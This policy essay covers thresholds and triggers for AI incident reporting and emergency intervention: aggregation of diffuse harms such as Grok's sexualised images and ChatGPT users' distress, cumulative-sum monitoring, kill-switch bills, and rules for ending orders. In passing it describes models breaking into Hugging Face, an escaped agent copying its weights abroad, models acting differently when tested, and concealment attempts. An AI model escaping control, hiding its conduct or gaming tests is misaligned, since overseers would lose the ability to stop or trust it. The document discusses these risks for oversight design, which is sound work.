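California's SB 53 applies its thresholds to the harm from "a single incident". Suppose a chatbot contributes to two suicides a week, in different towns and after unrelated conversations. That makes 104 deaths in a year, about twice SB 53's threshold of 50. But if each death is a separate incident, the developer compares only one death with the threshold each time, and nobody has to work out the total. (SB 53's list of dangerous conduct would probably exclude these deaths anyway.) The Future of Life Institute's model bill would cover them because it adds up deaths over 12 months.

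The EU AI Act mentions harm that spreads "at scale across the value chain" but, as Gomez and colleagues note, provides no usable test for it. A company may deliberately split incidents to stay below a threshold, but diffuse harm goes unreported even when everyone is honest.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

On December 31, 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture that his company's chatbot, Grok, had made of him in a bikini. Users of the social network X then flooded Grok's public account with requests to undress real women and children in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

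Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised, and each used its own definition. The broadest estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used the simplest definition, based only on clothing.

| Source | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
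| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 | People in sexual positions or revealing clothing, including swimwear | About 65%, or 3 million |

The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that Grok made 4.6 million images in total over 11 days. Scaling up to that total, the Center estimated that about 23,000 were sexualised images of children. Allowing only for sampling error, the range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

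None of these definitions depends on whether the people shown consented. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, calls all 3 million images non-consensual, which the Center's method can't establish. The entry also counts the whole episode as one incident, but someone else could as easily count one per victim, per user or per image.

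SB 53's thresholds cover deaths, injuries and property damage, so even three million humiliating images would not meet them, whether counted one by one or together. An aggregation rule helps only if the law already covers that kind of harm.

Severity scales have a similar gap. Gomez and colleagues rate a single image at level 2 or 3 out of 5 and say that millions together reach level 4 or 5. But they also report that the case scored level 3 in several categories of their scale and no higher in any of them, and the scale has no way to combine scores across categories.

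Officials could learn about images on a public website without an incident report. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January 2026 but had not reached a decision by mid-October, according to *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026). Harm in private conversations is much harder for outsiders to find.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

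The best-known figures on such harm come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated how many users showed signs of three kinds of trouble. The totals in the last column are based on a figure of more than 800 million weekly users, reported by the technology newsletter Platformer.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, out of 800 million |
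|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Later accounts sometimes merge these categories. For example, Gomez and colleagues give 0.07% as the share of users with risk factors for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation", but the original 0.07% covers only psychosis and mania. The separate figure for suicidal planning is about twice as large. Adding the rows would overcount users, because some appear in more than one.

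The table counts signs of distress, not injuries that ChatGPT caused. Many of these people would have been ill without it. Because the signs are so rare, small detection errors can also distort the estimates. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, it would produce about 800,000 false positives a week, more than the estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and that small changes in method can change the results a lot.

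*An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) raised OpenAI's count of weekly users to more than 900 million but gave no new estimate of how many were in distress. Clinical evidence has started to appear. In a study at one large medical centre, 61% of "AI psychosis" cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis (reported in Dolan, *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, 2026). Hospital records, unlike transcripts, can confirm an illness, but records from one centre can't show how common such cases are among hundreds of millions of users.

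### Adding related incidents together

The EU's rules for financial companies, DORA, contain a working aggregation rule. Under the European Commission's delegated regulation, a company must treat smaller incidents as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

1. they happened at least twice within six months;
2. they have the same apparent root cause;
3. together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

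Most companies covered by DORA must check every month for small incidents that add up to a reportable one. Suppose a faulty update locks customers out of a large bank's payment app three times in four months. Each failure lasts an hour, affects 45,000 different customers and costs the bank €40,000, so the bank doesn't have to report any one of them alone. Together they affect 135,000 customers and cost €120,000, which exceeds two of DORA's thresholds, 100,000 clients and €100,000, so the bank has to report them.

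A bank can usually trace repeated failures to one piece of software, but "the same cause" is harder to define for a model that millions of people use in different ways. If the model itself counts as the cause, every harm involving it belongs to one incident, and any popular chatbot would be permanently over the threshold. If each user's request counts as a separate cause, the Grok images had thousands of unrelated causes, because the users didn't coordinate.

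Gomez and colleagues propose three kinds of shared cause, "technical, capability, and contextual", each with its own time window. A more practical test might be whether one change by the developer would have prevented most of the harm. The Grok images meet this test, because one product decision let thousands of users request them. When X limited image-making through Grok's account to paying users on January 8, the number of images fell significantly, Conger and colleagues report.

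The ChatGPT figures only partly pass this test. OpenAI estimates that a model update cut unsuitable responses by 65% to 80%, so the model's behaviour was a shared cause of those responses, though not of the users' illnesses. Gomez and colleagues point out that, for a single conversation, nobody can say whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

Some patterns also involve more than one company's products. A person in crisis may use two chatbots, and neither developer would know about the other's conversations. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, argue that finding such patterns would require shared definitions, compatible record formats and agreements to exchange data. Until those exist, a developer could still apply an aggregation rule to its own products.

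### A tolerance on the rate of harm

An aggregation rule works for a burst of related incidents, but not for continuous harm. For example, some ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis every week. A rule that added them all up would trigger in the first week and stay triggered, so an authority would learn nothing from it.

For these "standing conditions", Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerance, an idea borrowed from finance. A bank expects some fraud every month and escalates only when losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England also makes firms decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

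For AI, the proposal has three steps. Developers and regulators first agree on categories of harm. Developers then measure each category continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots. The last step is to define which events require a report, such as a sudden spike, a sustained increase or a rate above a fixed limit.

Sustained increases are the hardest of these to detect, because each week may look almost normal. Factories have long used the cumulative-sum method, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, to find small, lasting changes in quality. Each week, the authority takes the number of reports *x* and subtracts the baseline *b* and an allowance *k* for ordinary variation. It adds the result to a running total *S*, which can never fall below zero:

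*S*(this week) = max(0, *S*(last week) + *x* − *b* − *k*).

The method signals when *S* passes a limit *h*. Suppose an authority normally receives 100 complaints a week about a chatbot, and the number rises to 120 and stays there. If the allowance is 10 and *h* is 40, each week adds 120 − 100 − 10 = 10 to *S*.

| Week after the rise | Complaints | Running total | Signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 10 | No |
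| 2 | 120 | 20 | No |
| 3 | 120 | 30 | No |
| 4 | 120 | 40 | No, because 40 only equals the limit |
| 5 | 120 | 50 | Yes |

Suppose a chatbot usually causes 100 complaints a week, and the number rises to 120 and stays there. A rule that fires only when a single week exceeds 130 would never fire, even though the chatbot would have caused 100 extra complaints by the end of the fifth week.

Real counts vary from week to week, which narrows the gap between the two rules. If complaints arrive independently and average 120 a week, about one week in six will exceed 130, so the single-week rule would take about six weeks on average to fire. The cumulative sum would still take about five. Its greater advantage is that it gives fewer false alarms. If the average stayed at 100, the single-week rule would fire by chance about once in 11 years, and the cumulative sum less than once a century. Both would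 do worse in practice, since one news story can prompt a wave of complaints.

The floor at zero keeps a long run of ordinary weeks from delaying the response to a later rise in complaints. An ordinary week of 100 complaints lowers the total by 10, so without a floor, a normal year would take it down to −520. If complaints then rose to 120 a week, the total would need 57 weeks to pass 40.

The allowance sets the smallest rise that the method can reliably detect. A lasting rise to 110 complaints a week adds nothing to the total on average. One week with 200 complaints adds 90 and triggers a signal immediately. But a single week with 135 would trigger only the single-week rule, so an authority might sensibly use both that rule and the running total.

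Grok's fourteenfold rise in images was noticeable without elaborate statistics. The method would be more useful for a chatbot that became slightly worse for vulnerable users after an update, because people outside the company might not notice the change for months.

### Problems with baselines

Developers and researchers have no agreed categories for these harms. Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Claude, which overlaps with OpenAI's categories but doesn't match them. This prevents comparisons between companies, but a tolerance is mainly used to compare a company with its own past, so a consistent definition matters more than a shared one. The exact definition can also make little difference, as the Grok estimates show. Even if every image from the nine days before the surge had been sexualised, the lowest estimate of sexualised images for the next nine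 days would be almost six times as high.

Measuring consistently over time may also be difficult. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its tools keep changing. A regulator could require a company to run the old and new methods side by side for a few weeks before switching, which would show how much of any change in the results came from the new method.

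A more serious problem is that companies might choose their own baselines. In the complaints example, a company that set the allowance at 20 instead of 10 would never have to report the rise to 120. The EU's Digital Services Act already relies on large platforms to assess their own risks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) finds that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The Bank of England's approach has the same weakness because firms set their own tolerances, although a supervisor can challenge them.

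The regulator should therefore set the formula, and outsiders should check the counts. Researchers could sample Grok's images because they were public. For private conversations, an auditor would need access to a random sample, with strong protection for users. Investigators can demand records even if no tolerance has been set, and several American states had subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety by June 2026, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). But regular measurements could provide the first warning, since a subpoena usually comes after someone has become worried.

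Incident counts can also rise because a product has more users, even if it is no more dangerous. If ChatGPT grew from 800 million to 900 million weekly users and 0.07% of them still showed signs of psychosis or mania, the number of people showing those signs would rise from 560,000 to 630,000. The same growth would raise weekly complaints from 100 to 112.5 and push the cumulative sum past its threshold in week 17.

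Dividing by the number of users solves this only if people's habits stay the same. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use it more often over time and that the user base is becoming more diverse. Someone who sends twice as many messages has more chances to trigger a detector, so the share of users flagged can rise even if the share of messages flagged does not. A regulator should ask for both rates. It should also ask for the total, because the extra 70,000 people need help whether or not the model has changed.

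Finally, a method that detects change treats a stable harm as normal. In December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements. Meta had identified the risk, which stayed "largely unchanged" over its first four annual reports for Facebook and Instagram. A trigger that responds only to increases might not have fired in any of those four years. The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still contest it.

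Updating the baseline automatically can make this worse. Suppose complaints grow by 1% a week and the baseline is the average of the previous eight weeks. Over a year, complaints rise from 100 to about 168 a week, but each week they are only four to eight above the baseline. That is within the allowance of 10, so the running total stays at zero.

A tolerance therefore needs a fixed ceiling as well as a test for change. For sexualised images of children, the ceiling should be zero. The EU has gone beyond thresholds and banned AI "nudification" tools from December 2026, as Vergnolle notes. For distress among chatbot users, zero is impossible, because people who are already ill will keep using chatbots. A regulator could instead limit the model's failures, such as how often it encourages a delusion when replying to users with signs of psychosis. OpenAI already measures something close to this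 in live traffic, but it has published how far the rate of unsuitable replies fell, not the rate itself. A regulator would need that rate to set a ceiling.

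## From reporting to intervention: who decides, and when it ends

If a chatbot starts encouraging delusions more often, a duty to report this causes its developer some work and perhaps some embarrassment. An order to switch the chatbot off also affects everyone who uses it for something else.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model could then find security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them. The department acted on evidence of this weakness, not on a count of victims. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the controls applied only to foreign nationals. But Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users until the department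 lifted the controls later that month.

### What a needless shutdown costs

A needless shutdown causes immediate harm, mostly to people who had no part in the problem. Suppose a hospital network uses a model to sort emergency calls. If an official orders the model taken offline, some patients will wait longer and one may die. The official has to weigh that possible death against the deaths the model might cause if it keeps running, and the public will more readily blame the official for a death the order caused. Officials therefore have a reason to wait too long, much as developers have reasons to report too late.

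SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar worry about businesses that depend on a model.

Partial measures do less damage than a full shutdown. An official could, for example, bar a model's agents from the open internet while leaving its chatbot running. By the cost-loss rule, a less damaging measure is worth taking at a lower probability of disaster, so officials will tend to act late if the law offers only a full shutdown.

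A shutdown is also much more likely than a report to lead to a lawsuit, because a company losing millions of dollars a day has good reason to sue. American courts have long let officials act first in an emergency and defend the decision later. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed health inspectors to destroy poultry they judged rotten without holding a hearing first, because the owner could sue afterwards. The same principle could probably justify an AI shutdown, but the agency would have to show a judge what evidence it had at the time.

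Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, the Commerce Department would ask a court to block a model's release, so a judge would decide before any block took effect (Neely 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). This suits a planned release, when there is time for a hearing. It would work less well against an agent that is already spreading, unless a judge could issue a temporary order within hours. Neely argues that the burden of proof, the meaning of "imminent" and who may apply to the court will matter more than the headline numbers.

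Much of the evidence would come from outside evaluators. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that developers could pay them if the payment did not affect their independence. That independence may be hard to guarantee. Rif Saurous of METR, which evaluates models itself, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

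### Powers in force and powers proposed

The European Commission has had the power to restrict general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The EU AI Act sets out roughly this path:

1. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses "a concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The alert must give facts and reasons.
2. The Commission can demand documents from the provider and evaluate the model.
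3. It can discuss remedies with the provider and make the provider's commitments binding.
4. It can require safeguards if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can act without an alert and need not act on one. No number of deaths or amount of damage defines when it should act. The Act's figure of 10^25 training operations only concerns which models are in scope. A provider that ignores a required measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This process seems better suited to a danger that emerges over weeks than to an agent that escaped an hour ago.

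California has no such power yet. Newsom revived the shutdown idea in September 2026 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). In November the state published recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, that would let it order "an immediate shutdown in an emergency" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The governor's announcement gives no number or list of evidence for deciding what counts as an "emergency".

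Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes a state power that would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The engineers who know the system best would therefore act first, with the state as a backstop. But a company that tries to contain an agent and fails has not refused, and that may be the more dangerous case. Legislators would need to cover inability as well as refusal.

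The same recommendations would shorten California's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and require large developers to show they can shut down their models. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the Legislature on "real shutdown authority".

In Congress, the outline of the SAFE AI Act proposes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", in the words of Representative Sara Jacobs. Her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises due process and leaves states free to adopt stronger rules, but sets no numeric threshold for the danger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* fairly describes both this phrase and California's "emergency" as "standards of judgment, not measurements". The word "serious" also caused the most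 trouble when researchers tested WHO's notification questions.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, is more specific about which events should trigger intervention. These include loss of control, a model's attempts at concealment, and unintended conduct that causes a minimum amount of harm. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow or shut down a system after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Developers could pay up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for never having built the required shutdown mechanism.

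The bill's scope may be too narrow. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that it covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million of computing, and that the shutdown power applies when a "deployed" model causes catastrophic harm. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a similar model acting alone might fall outside the bill. The Department could correct some of this, because the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

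| Power | Status | Who decides | What justifies action | Number for the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2026 | European Commission | Measures "necessary and appropriate" | None |
| California's recommendations | Proposal, November 2026 | State officials | "An emergency" in which a company refuses to act | None in the announcement |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline, November 2026 | Federal government | "A serious and immediate danger" | None in the announcement |
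| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, July 2026 | Secretary of Homeland Security | A list of triggering events | A minimum level of harm for one kind of event |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, July 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Unpublished | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion |

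### A number, a reasoned decision or open discretion

Legislators can tie a numeric threshold to an intervention in three ways. Under an automatic design, the measure begins when the threshold is reached, as a stock-market halt does. Under a guided design, an official must then decide by a deadline whether to act and publish reasons, even if the decision is to do nothing. Under open discretion, the official acts whenever action seems necessary. Most of the powers in the table are close to open discretion.

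Decades of US disaster declarations show how such discretion works. After a storm, a state's governor asks for federal help, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) makes a recommendation, and the president decides. FEMA divides the estimated cost of public damage and emergency work by the state's population and compares the result with an indicator. The indicator rose from $1 a person in 1986 to $1.89 by late 2024, or $18.9 million for a state of 10 million people. FEMA also considers insurance, local concentrations of damage and other recent disasters.

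The indicator is not binding. Federal law forbids refusing an area help solely because of an arithmetic formula based on income or population. In April 2025 FEMA turned down Washington State's request for help after a severe windstorm the previous November, although the state had estimated the damage at about $34 million, more than twice what the indicator required. In its refusal, FEMA said only that federal assistance was "not warranted".

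The economists Thomas Garrett and Russell Sobel measured political influence on these decisions in *The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments* (2003), using disaster declarations and spending from the 1990s. States that mattered more to the president's election had higher rates of declaration, and states with members on the congressional committees overseeing FEMA received more money. Garrett and Sobel estimated that politics rather than need explained nearly half of disaster relief.

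*Political Disaster* (2011), by the political scientist Andrew Reeves, found that from 1981 to 2004 a highly competitive state could expect about twice as many disaster declarations as an electorally uncompetitive one. The pattern appeared only after a 1988 law widened the president's discretion. That makes it less likely that part of the gap came from governors, who must request a declaration first, asking more often in competitive states. Reeves also found that a declaration gained the president about one percentage point of the vote in that state.

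These studies are about giving out money, which is popular, whereas shutting down a widely used model would anger many voters, so the bias might be towards inaction. A shutdown order would also single out one company, often a large employer and political donor, so the public would have reason to ask whether officials had treated its rivals the same way.

Replacing the official with a formula would create a different problem, because a formula can miss emergencies its designers didn't anticipate. In March 2020 President Donald Trump declared a nationwide emergency over COVID-19, and by April 11 he had declared a major disaster in all 50 states for the first time in American history. The legal definition of a major disaster mentions hurricanes, earthquakes and floods but not epidemics. An automatic rule based on damage to public property would not have been triggered, because a virus doesn't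 damage property. A formula for AI incidents would fail in the same way if the next dangerous event caused a kind of harm that nobody had thought to count.

A guided design is meant to limit favouritism while still allowing officials to respond to surprises. For AI, a rule might say that if an agent has reached computers at three outside organisations, or its developer cannot confirm within an hour that it has stopped, a named official must decide within six hours whether to order a restriction. The official could also act before either threshold is met, but would have to explain why. Under such a rule, the Hugging Face break-in could have required a decision, even if the right one was to leave OpenAI's public models running.

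FEMA's system uses a numeric threshold but doesn't require officials to explain their decisions, so the disaster studies don't show how well a guided design with both would work. Published reasons can also be uninformative. WHO's emergency committees have recommended declarations without saying which criteria an event met. The duty to explain would need to specify the questions an official must answer: what evidence there is, what the official expects to happen without an order, who depends on the AI system, and why a smaller measure isn't enough. Officials could withhold security details temporarily, provided a court could see them.

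Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends contingency powers that are "automatically activated" under pre-defined conditions, with judicial limits and strict transparency. Only the authority to act starts automatically, so this is closer to a guided design than an automatic one. Officials could then demand data quickly or impose temporary restrictions. Chatham House also distinguishes a kill switch, which shuts down or pauses a system, from a circuit breaker inside a model, which trips when the model's output meets a set condition. A developer could let a circuit breaker work without human approval, since blocking one answer does little harm.

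### The response behind the trigger

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) divide the response to a loss of control incident into detection, escalation and containment. They define loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. A year before the Hugging Face incident, they found no clear threshold at which such a failure should trigger an emergency response.

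Somani and colleagues also found no agreement on the best warning signs. Detection relied on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with few checks by outsiders. A model may behave differently when it is being tested, so a trigger based on test results alone could fail to activate in a real emergency. The researchers recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and a set of criteria for detection, which would give officials something specific to look for.

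For escalation, they recommend written procedures and regular exercises. Exercises would reveal practical gaps that a statute can't, such as an official who has the power to order a shutdown but no phone number for the engineer who can perform it. They could also measure how long a shutdown takes. If engineers need nine hours to stop every copy of a model, but the threshold leaves only six hours to prevent serious harm, either the threshold is too high or the shutdown mechanism is too slow.

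Containment is the hardest part of a response to guarantee. Somani and colleagues write that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and that measures may fail if a system has already gained significant control over resources. A developer can stop a model on its own servers, but if the model has copied its weights to rented computers in another country, an order to the developer won't stop those copies. Officials would need the help of cloud companies, network operators and foreign governments. Models that anyone can download pose the same problem as soon as they are released. This is a strong reason to base intervention triggers on early signs of escape, so that officials can act while the developer still has the only copy.

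### Different conditions for starting and stopping

In April 2021, German legislators passed the "federal emergency brake", which set automatic thresholds for both starting and ending COVID-19 restrictions. A night curfew and limits on personal contacts took effect in a district two days after new cases over seven days had exceeded 100 per 100,000 inhabitants for three consecutive days. The restrictions ended two days after the rate had stayed below 100 for five consecutive working days.

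Ignoring Sundays, suppose a district's daily rates are 96, 103, 98, 104, 106, 107, 99, 101, 98, 97, 96, 95 and 94. A rule that switched the curfew whenever the rate crossed 100 would start or end it six times in 13 days. Under the German rule, residents would have one curfew to plan around, starting on day 8 and ending on day 15, instead of three short ones.

Another reason to ask for more evidence at the end is that a curfew can itself reduce infections. A low rate may show only that the curfew is working, and cases could rise again once it stops. Germany's national rate began to fall within days of the law taking effect, too soon for the law to have caused the whole decline. This shows how hard it is to tell whether people still need a measure while it is in force.

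This problem is worse for AI, because a model that is switched off causes no incidents. A stand-down rule based on new incidents would allow it to be restarted the next day. The rule has to depend on whether the developer has removed the cause. American aviation regulators took this approach with the Boeing 737 MAX, which they grounded on March 13, 2019, three days after its second fatal crash. The absence of crashes while the planes were grounded was not evidence that they were safe. The regulators lifted the order 20 months later, after approving changes to the flight-control software and new pilot training requirements.

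For an AI model, a comparable rule could require the developer to explain the failure and let an independent tester run the repaired model under recreated conditions. If the model passed, it could return in stages, first without internet access and then with a limited number of agents. Passing one test can't prove that a model is safe, particularly if it behaves differently when tested, so the stages should include close monitoring. The requirements for return should also be achievable. No developer could prove that a model would never escape again, so requiring that proof would turn a temporary order into a permanent ban.

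### Expiry dates and reviews

A stand-down rule can fail if nobody checks whether its conditions have been met. An expiry date still ends the measure in that case, unless someone renews it. The German brake expired on June 30, 2021, and WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

An expiry date does little to limit a measure if the official who imposed it can easily renew it. Under the US National Emergencies Act, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it. President Jimmy Carter declared one in November 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis, and presidents kept renewing it for more than four decades after the hostages came home.

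An AI law could make an emergency order harder to renew than to issue. For example, an official acting alone could suspend a model for 72 hours, but would need a judge's approval to continue for 14 days and new evidence for each extension. The government could then act quickly while it knows little, but would need more proof as investigators have time to find it. A developer might wait for the order to lapse, so a court should be able to extend it when the developer has withheld records or left the fault unrepaired.

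Germany's experience also shows why a law needs to specify where people can challenge a measure. The statute imposed the curfew directly, so residents had no local order to contest, and opponents took their complaints straight to the Federal Constitutional Court. The court upheld the curfew and the contact limits in November 2021, five months after they had expired. A ruling that late can guide the next law, but it would come too late to save much business for a company whose model had been offline the whole time.

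After each order ends, a reviewer who had no part in it should publish what officials knew, what they expected and what happened. Reviews should also cover cases in which officials considered an order and decided against it, because a record of shutdowns alone can show false alarms but not emergencies in which nobody acted.
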